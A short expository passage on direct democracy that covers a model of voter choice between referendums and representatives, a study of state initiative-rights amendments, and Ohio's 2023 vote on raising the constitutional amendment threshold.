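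Voters might also be poor at choosing which issues to decide themselves. *Direct Democracy Versus Representative Democracy* (Correa Lopera, 2019) models a choice between voting on a policy before anyone knows which one will suit the circumstances and electing a politician who will know but may be biased. Voters prefer a politician if most care mainly about whether the policy suits the circumstances, and a referendum if most share the same ideological bias. Voters in this model therefore prefer to decide for themselves when new information is least likely to change their minds.

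Signature requirements let citizens move an issue from parliament to the ballot without asking politicians, but politicians can try to change the requirements. Matsusaka (2025) collected every amendment on initiative and referendum rights proposed for an American state constitution between 1955 and 2024, and classified each by whether it would make ballot measures easier or harder to propose and pass. Legislators in every state except Delaware need voters' approval to amend the constitution, but they can still make signatures harder to collect by passing ordinary laws, as Florida's legislature did in 2025.

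In August 2023, Ohio's legislature asked voters to raise the threshold for passing future constitutional amendments from a simple majority to 60%. Voters rejected the change by 57% to 43%. Three months later, about 57% of voters approved an amendment protecting abortion rights, which would have failed under the proposed threshold.
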